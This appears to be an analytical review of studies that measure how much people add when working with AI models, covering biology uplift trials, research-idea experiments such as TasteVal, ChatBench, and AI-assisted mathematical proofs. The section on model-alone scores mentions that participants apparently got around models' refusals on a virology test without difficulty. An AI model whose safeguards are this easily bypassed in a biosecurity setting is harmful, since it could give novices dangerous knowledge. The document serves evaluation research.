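There are simpler explanations. Participants answered only 18 of these questions, so 27.8 percent is five correct answers, and the best model's rate would give about four. A few participants also found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early. The participants could search the web, whereas the researchers gave the models a single prompt. A model with a search tool might have closed the gap without human help.

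The questions may not have been open-ended. The paper calls the exam short-answer in one place and single-choice in another, and one participant's notes discuss the answer choices. The result is compatible with real synergy, but one extra correct answer is too little to establish it.

### Whose answer it was

If a model answers a question correctly when given only the question, the answer is the model's, because it was complete before the participant contributed anything. A participant who pastes in the question and submits the result only passes the answer on, and would not usually be an inventor under the US patent office's 2024 guidance.

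We can't tell from average scores how often participants contributed something the models lacked. On the pathogen test, participants and the average model each got about 41 percent right, but possibly on different questions, so an evaluator would have to compare their answers question by question. If a participant correctly answered a question that the models alone nearly always got wrong, the participant or their web search probably contributed something.

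A correct answer is also much less than a complete plan. The test writers had already described each situation and chosen the questions, and for most tests they had listed the possible answers. Someone planning real work would have none of this to start from. The written tests therefore show that models can supply much of the knowledge a plan needs, but not that a model would put the whole plan together for a novice who asked. The coding tasks come closer to planning, and their results varied widely. On one, novices with models scored 78 percent and novices without them scored 17 percent, while on another both groups scored zero.

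*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the bench trial by Hong and colleagues, points out that researchers have hardly explored what happens when a novice designs a protocol with AI but trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then no longer be much of an obstacle.

Scale Labs concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model's capability. This is true of the novices in the study, but their poor use of the models is not a reliable safeguard. On the molecular biology test, a novice with the right model could have done better by copying its answers, and someone could explain that to them in one sentence.

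### What the researchers put into the model's score

In all of these comparisons, the model-alone score, M, also reflects the skill of the researchers who set the model up. If that skill raises M, the human's added value will look too low, because it compares a novice using a model with an expert using one.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general assistant tasks with three scaffolds, the programs that organize a model's steps and give it tools. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same tasks was only 6 points, so the scaffold's effect depends heavily on the model.

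The objection is weak for the written biology tests. Zhang and colleagues used the standard multiple-choice prompt from Inspect, a public evaluation program, with no worked examples. A novice could have typed much the same prompt, so the researchers deserve little credit for the answers. The models also ran without the long conversations and second opinions that participants could use. More skilled researchers would probably have raised M, making the human's added value even more negative.

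Part of the novices' shortfall on two of the tests may come from picking a weaker model. The scores of 49.2 and 60.5 percent in the table apparently belong to the best model on each of these tests, since Zhang and colleagues cite them as examples of its lead. Researchers can identify that model from the scores, but a participant has to guess. An average over the models on offer would therefore be a fairer comparison.

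In the medical study, the objection applies to the scenarios, which three doctors wrote. When tested alone, the models received the full text, so their 94.9 percent score depends partly on the doctors' choice of which symptoms to mention. Many participants got that choice wrong when they described the case themselves.

M can also be too low. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A participant who beats such a score may have contributed only a way around the refusals, and no biology. Getting around them was apparently not difficult, since only about one in ten participants with models mentioned trouble with safeguards. In one section, the researchers also left out part of the instructions and graded people on seven criteria but the models on ten, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

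Evaluators could deal with most of this by measuring M twice, once with a plain prompt that any novice could write and once with the best setup that experts can build. The plain-prompt score is the right baseline for measuring what a novice adds. The difference between the two scores is what the experts added, and they deserve as much credit for it as the model does.

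## Research ideas: experiments that vary who has the idea and fix who carries it out

In the bench trial, each participant planned the work and carried it out, so the researchers had to reconstruct from notebooks which part had gone wrong. An experimenter can avoid this by splitting the two jobs in advance. If workers of similar skill carry out ideas from people and from models, any consistent difference in the results should come from the ideas. Two experiments on AI research use this design. A third, on consumer products, separates having ideas from choosing among them.

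### Experts and models direct the same programmer

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well 20 language models and 24 human experts design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published a separate example, in which the goal is to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts unseen text as well as possible.

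The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, a coding agent that is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

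The Coder may not fill significant gaps in a description, interpret the results or suggest next steps. Another model first checks each description and rejects any so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. This is close to the AZT test for a complete idea, and the Coder is much nearer to a "pair of hands" than the NIH scientists were.

### Measuring an idea in hours of computing

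Jaffe and Sherburn score a Researcher by how much computing it saves. They compare a model's run with the expert's at the lower of the two final scores. The run that ended lower counts as having used all 40 hours, and the other counts as having used only the hours it took to reach that score. The expert's hours divided by the model's hours give the compute multiplier:

- If the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2.
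- If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

A model's overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another cancel out. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into expert units. The method favors the experts because their baseline is the best of about three human attempts at each task, while a model's figure averages six runs per task.

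Claude Opus 5.5 still reached 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also came out ahead of the experts, but their intervals include 1. Attempts by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for attempts by experts.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores show no such acceleration. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged only 1.14. The two results are compatible because improvement usually slows late in a run, when a slightly better score can take many more hours. The 2.3 multiplier therefore measures speed and doesn't mean that the model's ideas were more than twice as good.

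Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known components and 20 percent only tuned an existing recipe. Conception doesn't require new components, since Morse also combined things he had learned from others. The tasks therefore compare how skillfully people and models combine known components, and give little evidence about who would have a radically new idea.

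### Was the comparison fair to the experts?

The experts had to learn how to write for the Coder. In their best attempts, they proposed about 49 experiments each, and the checking model rejected an average of 5.6. Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and had an average of 0.5 rejected. Three quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out too much, and their rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first and last ten hours of computing. Rejections used no computing time, so they did not directly lower an expert's score, but they may have pushed experts toward experiments that were easy to describe. Practice on a separate task with the same Coder would reduce this problem.

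The fixed executor may also suit some Researchers better than others. The Coder and the checking model were both Claude Opus 4.8. The highest-scoring Researcher was a newer Claude, and it may describe experiments in a way that an older Claude easily follows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored above the experts with the same Coder, so similarity between Claude models is probably not the whole explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different Coder could change both the multipliers and the trend.

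The experiment also tested whether splitting the work does harm. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference that could easily be chance. But the split is least likely to harm a model that directs another copy of itself. No expert worked without the split, so the experiment can't show what people lose when they can't see the code.

These figures also give a rough idea of what the experts added to the model. A score of 1 is the performance of the best experts directing Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 directing itself scored 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so even the best of about three experts was not clearly better at directing the model than the model itself.

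Every Researcher, human or model, started from a problem that Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen, with the data and a way of scoring progress already in place. To see how much the scoring mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data in versions of four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not try these versions, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

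An uplift evaluator should be less strict than patent law, which gives no credit for setting a goal, as in the dispute over the dog harness. If a model does half as well without a clear measure of success, whoever supplies that measure has made a real contribution, and many users could not supply it.

### Forty-three ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the ideas. Each of the 43 ideas went to a different researcher, and random assignment was meant to balance the researchers' skill. The researchers chose familiar topics from a list of seven in language processing, and each received a random idea from one of their chosen topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24. All 43 ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models.

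The researchers did not know whether a person or a model had written the idea they were carrying out. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and described the results in a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who did not know the source either, then rated the projects. In an earlier study, other experts had rated the same ideas before anyone carried them out. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

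| Rating | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings, and each difference was statistically significant. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on all four, but these differences are not significant if each idea counts once. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about the quality of AI ideas in general. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas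 lost their lead after execution, but not that the human ideas were better.

Despite random assignment, the people with human ideas worked for 113 hours on average and those with AI ideas for 94, which may have put the AI ideas at a slight disadvantage. Reviewers still gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

### Why a good idea on paper can disappoint

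Reviewers of written proposals often assumed the method would work and rated it on that basis. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on a simple alternative or needed a lot of compute. They also noticed missing comparisons that hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage.

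Reviewers can also give a proposal credit for work that is never done. One AI idea impressed reviewers partly because it included having native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. The same kind of substitution happened with six AI ideas and no human ones. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more after execution than the human ideas' scores did.

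Experts don't always agree about research proposals. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to compare pairs of proposals and looked for cases where people agreed. Even so, it estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time.

Under the AZT rule, disappointing results do not make an idea incomplete. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each human or AI idea, and Si and colleagues checked that these affected only experimental details, not the core method. On this evidence, the model's ideas were mostly complete but not especially good. An evaluator testing whether a model can supply a dangerous plan needs to measure completeness and quality separately.

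In the one clear failure of conception, a researcher received an idea so vague that they had to work out the method themselves. Si and colleagues excluded the project, which was reasonable for comparing ideas as written, but an evaluator measuring how often a model's plans are complete would have to count it.

The line between an idea and its details was also less clear than the rule suggests. Researchers filled in or changed details of the prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas, but only 7 times for the 24 AI ideas. Since all of the ideas were about prompting, some of those details may have been important. If so, part of the credit for the human ideas belongs to the people who carried them out. The Coder in *TasteVal* would have sent back a seriously incomplete description.

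### What has changed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The model behind these ideas is now more than two years old and, unlike later systems, it was not given the results of any experiment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that carries out models' ideas automatically and used the results to guide the search for better ones. Within ten rounds, the search found a recipe that trained a small language model in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. The Researchers in *TasteVal* were also shown each result before proposing the next experiment. Feedback and better models could both help explain why Opus 5.5 did so well when the 2024 model's ideas had disappointed, but we can't tell from the two studies which matters more.

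Models are still weaker when they have to choose the question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models' research ideas still fall far short of those of human research communities. Part of that comparison depends on whether a proposal matches something people worked on, which undervalues good ideas that nobody else had. But reviewers also rated the proposals 11 points below human papers, whether or not they matched.

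Agents can also fail when they are given a ready-made question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor judges of what was worth publishing and had trouble backing out of dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, but the tasks had no clean scoring program, which makes them more like ordinary research than the tasks in *TasteVal*.

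### Having ideas and choosing among them

A person who gets 20 ideas from a model still has to pick one. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied this step in an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each person or pair wrote five ideas for a real business problem, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Expert graders did not know who had used AI.

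Compared with people working alone without AI, people working alone with AI wrote proposals that were 0.37 standard deviations better. Pairs did 0.24 better without AI and 0.39 better with it. Participants with AI had better initial ideas, before anyone had chosen or developed one. But they chose their best idea only about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI and 20 percent for a random choice among five. The ideas the AI users chose were still better, because their ideas were better on average.

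Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's approval made people less critical, or that people understood an idea less well when they had developed it with AI. The AI users may also have had a harder choice. The gap between the best and worst of the five ideas was about the same with and without AI, but the best two may have been closer together with AI. To measure choosing by itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same five ideas. The 37 percent also doesn't measure the model's own judgment, since participants may not have asked it which idea to choose.

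The experiment provides less evidence about whether the ideas came from the participants or the AI, because it had no model-alone arm and many participants took more than three quarters of their final text from the AI. The graders also judged the ideas only on paper, as the first reviewers did in the study by Si and colleagues. AI raised the ratings for novelty and business potential but made no significant difference to those for feasibility. Some of the gain might therefore have disappeared if Procter & Gamble had tried to make the products.

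### How far the idea and its execution can be separated

These experiments support treating the idea and its execution as separate contributions. In *TasteVal*, the multiplier ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, although the same Coder did the programming for both. A difference that large is very unlikely to come from how well each model's descriptions suited the Coder.

How much an idea is worth depends on who carries it out. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) gave the same stored plans to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and to Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet succeeded more often with them, and Qwen did better with plans in prose than in a more rigid format. So testing a plan with a single executor can make it look bad when the only problem is its format.

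*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three older models on web tasks in every combination of planner and executor. On one of the two measures, mixed pairs generally did better than a model that carried out its own plans. This is some evidence against the worry that an executor always does better with plans from the same model. It also suggests that a pair's score isn't simply the sum of the planner's fixed planning skill and the executor's fixed execution skill, because then mixed pairs and same-model pairs would have the same average.

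An experiment with one executor therefore ranks ideas only for that executor. Opus 4.8 can carry out plans that a novice in Active Site's laboratory could not, and the researchers in the study by Si and colleagues had each published about 15 papers. A crossed design, in which several kinds of executor try the same plans, would show whether the ranking depends on the executor. A later section describes one.

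Separating the idea from its execution is also harder when the idea develops during the work. In the study by Si and colleagues, the whole idea was written down before anyone started carrying it out, as Burroughs Wellcome's was. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 reached its final solution over about 24 experiments, and may have had no complete idea until late in the run. This is more like the cases in which conception and reduction to practice happen together. The Researcher still deserves the credit, because it designed the experiments and interpreted the results. But the compute multiplier can't distinguish a good first idea from quick learning afterwards. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) offers a way to do that, by separately scoring an agent's choice of direction, its execution and its response to feedback within each run.

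## Questions answered alone and together: measuring what the pair adds

The experiments on research ideas fixed in advance who would come up with the idea and who would carry it out. People who ask a chatbot for help don't divide the work so clearly. They may copy its answer, correct it, or use the conversation to reach a solution that neither had at the start, and all three can raise the score by the same amount. Riedl and Weidmann try to tell these cases apart by estimating how good people are at working with a model separately from how good they are alone.

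*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. Each of 667 people answered three questions alone and then nine others with a model, earning ten cents per correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants had to give their own answer before opening the chat. Participants could not copy and paste the question, so they had to type it themselves. The analysis covers 11,008 answers.

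### Separating the person from the question

A raw percentage depends on which questions a person happened to get. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by placing people and questions on one scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one point higher and 27 percent if it is one point lower.

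Riedl and Weidmann use this formula twice, with different parameters for the two conditions:

- **Alone:** ability is the person's solo ability, and difficulty is the question's ordinary difficulty.
- **With a model:** ability is the person's collaborative ability plus a value for the model. Difficulty is the ordinary difficulty plus an adjustment for how much harder or easier that question is for people who have a model.

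In an invented example, a question has an ordinary difficulty of 1 and an adjustment of −0.2, and a model has a value of 0.8. Ana has a solo ability of 0 and a collaborative ability of 0.5, while Ben has a solo ability of 1 and a collaborative ability of 0.

| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 − 1 = −1, or 27% | (0.5 + 0.8) − 0.8 = 0.5, or 62% |
| Ben | 1 − 1 = 0, or 50% | (0 + 0.8) − 0.8 = 0, or 50% |

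Ben does better than Ana when each works alone, but Ana does better when each works with the model. The model's value of 0.8 describes how well people do when they work with it, not how well it scores alone, so this formula by itself can't show whether people are copying from it.

Because three solo answers reveal little about one person, the method pulls extreme estimates toward the average and carries the remaining uncertainty into every result. For the same reason, Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group. It also helps that different people answered the same questions with and without a model. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a similar formula for coding sessions in which everyone has a different task, so it has to estimate difficulty from the task's features.

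### The model's score depends on the test

People working alone answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly. After adjusting for question difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These gains are uplift because they are measured against people working alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy.

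They also report that GPT-4o scored 71 percent alone and Llama 39 percent, which would put the pairs ahead of both models. These figures match the scores that Chang and colleagues obtained by making the models reply with a single letter, so the models could not work through a calculation before answering. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely, as the models did in the chats. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in percent. The pair's score comes from participants who went straight to the chat.

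| Questions | Person alone | Pair | GPT-4o, one letter | GPT-4o, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 78 | 92 | 74 | 99 |
| High school math | 41 | 70 | 49 | 85 |
| College math | 28 | 52 | 44 | 73 |
| Physics | 55 | 84 | 96 | 97 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 80 | 72 |

When scores are weighted by the number of questions, the pair scored about 78 percent, and GPT-4o alone scored 71 or 87 percent depending on how the researchers tested it. The human therefore either added 7 points or subtracted 9. The free-answer score of 87 percent is the better baseline, because it is close to what participants would have scored by giving GPT-4o the full question and submitting its reply. The pair did worse than that baseline on everything except moral scenarios, where the difference could be chance.

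The results for Llama were different. By the same weighting, people alone scored 61 percent, Llama alone scored 64 percent with free answers, and the pairs scored 69 or 73 percent, depending on whether participants had to answer first. This is positive synergy, but much of it comes from people and Llama being good at different subjects. On the moral scenarios, Llama got 49 percent right and people alone got 79 percent. Someone who used Llama's answers for mathematics and physics and their own for moral questions would have scored about 70 percent without any real collaboration.

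### Questions the model fails by itself

Riedl and Weidmann argue that copying the model doesn't fully explain the gains, mainly because people also improved on questions that the model alone got right less than half the time. The gain on these questions was 0.80 points on the ability scale, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 69 percent. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.59 to 1.01 (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the assumptions). On the other questions, the gain was 1.40.

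This argument is weaker than it looks because the researchers sorted the questions by the models' one-letter answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on high school mathematics was 49 percent in that format and 85 percent with free-form answers, so it could probably solve many of the supposedly unsolvable questions in a chat. Participants could then have improved just by copying its answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' pilot studies, participants replaced a wrong answer with a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the model's.

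A second analysis, which uses free-response answers, gives better evidence. On questions where the person and the model would each probably have failed alone, pairs were 4.6 points more accurate than whichever of the two was more likely to be right on that question (interval 0.9 to 8.1). Even this gain could come from choosing well between the person's answer and the model's. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them is right 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A person who always recognized the right answer would therefore score 64 percent without anyone producing a new one.

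A pair has to beat that ceiling to show that it created something new. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that pairs whose human member is one standard deviation above average in collaborative skill beat it by 7.0 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 13.5. This is the closest the study comes to showing that pairs found answers neither side had. But the lower end of the interval is barely above zero, and the estimate assumes that errors are unrelated.

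Chang and colleagues looked at chat transcripts for questions that a model got wrong in more than 90 percent of its solo attempts but a pair answered correctly. In 49 percent of these chats with GPT-4o, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that the participant's wording had helped. In the rest, participants answered correctly without the model giving them the answer, though some must have guessed, since the questions were multiple choice.

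### Skill at working with a model

The evidence that solo and collaborative ability differ is stronger. A statistical model with two abilities per person predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 (interval 0.48 to 0.79) among participants who answered six questions alone. The second figure is probably more reliable because it uses twice as many solo answers. Even if the correlation were 0.79, solo ability would explain only about 62 percent of the variation in collaborative ability. An uplift trial that selects participants only by expertise therefore leaves important differences in collaborative ability uncontrolled.

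Solo ability helped about half as much when people had a model. The part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability helped most on questions the model tended to get right. So it seems to be largely skill at getting right answers from the model and recognizing them, and less at fixing its mistakes. If that holds for newer models, the skill will become more valuable as they improve.

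Riedl and Weidmann think good collaborators are better at judging what the model knows. They had GPT-4.1 rate each participant's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of this, such as supplying missing context or questioning an answer. Higher ratings went with better results in the chats, beyond any link with solo results (0.65, interval 0.02 to 1.26). The link with solo results was unclear (0.40, interval −0.16 to 0.99). A narrower rating that ignored signs such as greetings and thanks gave a larger effect (1.53, interval 0.48 to 2.57). Participants also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts were rated higher than usual for them.

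But a clear, complete prompt could earn a high rating and a good reply even if its writer had given no thought to what the model knew. The researchers controlled for length, spelling and similar features, but this only partly removes the problem. A better test would be a trial that taught some participants to think about the model's knowledge and gave the others equally long training in something else.

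### Advice without a conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analyzed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2021. The tasks were to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive and to answer logical-reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some people worked alone, and the rest saw an AI system's answer and confidence, usually with an explanation, but could not talk to it. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent, and the last two give the change in percentage points compared with people working alone.

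| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Where AI was right | Where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Law school test | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, so synergy was positive. But they gained only on questions the AI got right, and did worse than people without it on all 23 questions it got wrong. They were choosing between their own answer and the AI's, and they achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the advantage that perfect choices would have given them over the better of people alone and the AI alone. The law school test had only 20 questions, so their advantage there might disappear with a different set of questions.

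Riedl and Weidmann see the contrast as evidence that conversation produces gains that advice alone does not. That may be true, but "wrong" means different things in the two datasets. In the advice study, participants saw the AI's wrong answer. In the chat study, the model had usually failed a separate test but may still have given the participant the right answer. A fair comparison would sort the chats by what the model told the participant.

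### Adding, replacing and combining

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that comparing assisted people with unassisted people can't show how a gain arose. Imagine a person who gets four of ten questions right alone and seven with a model. The same gain of three could arise in several ways:

- **Adding:** the model alone gets three other questions right, and the person uses its answers for those.
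- **Replacing:** the model alone gets seven right, and the person copies everything.
- **Combining:** the model alone gets the same four right as the person, and they solve three more only by working together.

The model's total score would reveal the replacement, but only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish adding from combining.

Riedl and Rosas propose a general way to describe these differences. They divide the information two sources carry about an outcome into redundant information, which either source can supply; unique information, which only one has; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. Suppose the person and the model each hold one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct answer is also 0 or 1.

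- If the two bits are always the same and the answer equals them, the information is redundant.
- If the bits are unrelated and the answer equals the model's bit, the information is unique to the model.
- If the bits are unrelated and the answer is 1 only when they differ, the information is synergistic. Either bit alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, but both together settle it.

Most real cases are mixtures. Suppose the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1. Together the two bits provide 0.811 bits of information about the answer, and each alone provides 0.311. Riedl and Rosas calculate that 0.311 of the 0.811 bits are synergistic. A simpler method they use elsewhere counts the smaller of the two individual amounts as redundant and gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Amounts of synergy can therefore be compared only between studies that use the same method.

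Synergistic information can also arise without a jointly created idea. A pair that succeeds whenever either member would have succeeded alone is the mirror image of the last example and has the same 0.311 or 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that this kind of rule produces substantial synergistic information, even though one member already had the right answer each time the pair succeeded.

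They applied the method to 3,038 answers from people who had first committed to an answer of their own. The synergistic part was positive and the part unique to the model was zero. The researchers warn that the zero reflects their rough measure of the model's contribution, which was whether it usually got that question right in the one-letter test, and not that the model contributed nothing. Riedl and Rosas use a similar measure when they argue that copying can't explain gains on questions the model fails alone. By this kind of measure, a model that always fails a test provides no information about the outcome, even if it gives participants the right answer in the chat. Their distinctions are useful, but applying them to attribution would require measuring what the model said in each conversation.

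### How often pairs beat the better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports, in its summary of these results, that pairs gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Most of the AI systems were classifiers, which sort things into categories and can't hold a conversation.

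In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The earlier pattern therefore still holds on average. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in other ways, so dividing the task may not be the cause.

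Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone, and those 54 may differ in how fairly they tested it. The GPT-4o results show that how the AI is tested alone can reverse the sign of the person's contribution, and pooling many studies does not correct this.

### Delegation or a joint contribution

Under the Pannu conditions, a joint inventor must contribute significantly to the idea. The same standard can separate delegation from joint work in a chat. In 34 percent of the chats that Chang and colleagues analyzed, the participant delegated, passing the question to the model nearly unchanged and submitting its answer.

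The other 66 percent were not all joint work. Some participants left out part of the question, which made the question worse and did not contribute to the answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 chats in which the pair got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given the correct answer in only 36 percent of those chats.

If a model fails on the bare question but answers correctly when given the participant's prompt, that is good evidence that both contributed. It shouldn't matter whether the participant already had the knowledge used in the prompt. Riedl and Rosas count knowledge that a person can express only with the AI's help as synergistic, but an evaluator asking where the idea came from should credit the person. Rejecting the model's wrong answers and supplying the right ones more often than guessing would is also evidence that the participant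 contributed. A participant who sets up an equation that the model then solves has also contributed, if the model could not have set it up alone.

Choosing between two finished answers is a smaller contribution. To measure it, Riedl and Weidmann took 1,395 cases that they classified as having one right answer, either the participant's first answer or the model's. They added the share of correct first answers that participants kept to the share of correct model answers that they adopted. People who chose without regard to which answer was right would score 1, since someone who keeps 60 percent of their own answers adopts 40 percent of the model's. The participants scored 1.47. This suggests that they exercised judgment, but the classification again depends on one-letter answers. If the model's one-letter answer was wrong but its answer in the chat was right, a participant who merely agreed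 with it would seem to have chosen well.

Evaluators could test a participant's contribution more directly by giving the model the participant's first prompt many times, giving it the bare question equally often, and comparing the success rates. If the participant's prompt does no better, the participant added nothing at that stage. *ChatBench* includes 7,336 conversations that anyone can download, so researchers could try this without recruiting new participants.

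## Recent mathematical proofs: attributing a single result without a control group

A famous conjecture is usually proved only once, whereas researchers can give a model the same multiple-choice question a hundred times and count how often it succeeds. After a proof, the main evidence of who contributed what is the participants' own accounts. In the autumn of 2026, AI models played a large part in three such results: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science, and a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

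### A mathematician working with Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Alpöge chose the problem, a goal since childhood. Mathematicians had already proved a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, and the new argument derives from one of those proofs, by Stepanov. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work toward combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the proof repeats an operation called a theta lift, which turns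 one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested repeating it about √X times for a sum of length X over the primes.

Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of the kind of number theory in the later steps, so Claude probably supplied most of the finished argument. It is less clear who first had the ideas in the toy version. OpenAI's work also contributed. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a result it had announced, and ends on November 16.

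Claude compiled that timeline afterwards, and Alpöge warns that the parts where Claude was the expert are paraphrased from a summary that might make no sense. A patent court would want better corroboration than a history written by one of the contributors. Alpöge's own account could be biased in either direction, since mathematicians want credit for their ideas and Anthropic benefits if Claude looks capable. Dated logs of the conversations would be much better evidence.

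### A proof that two researchers rewrote

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft whose author, like most of the field, believed that no method could lower either exponent.

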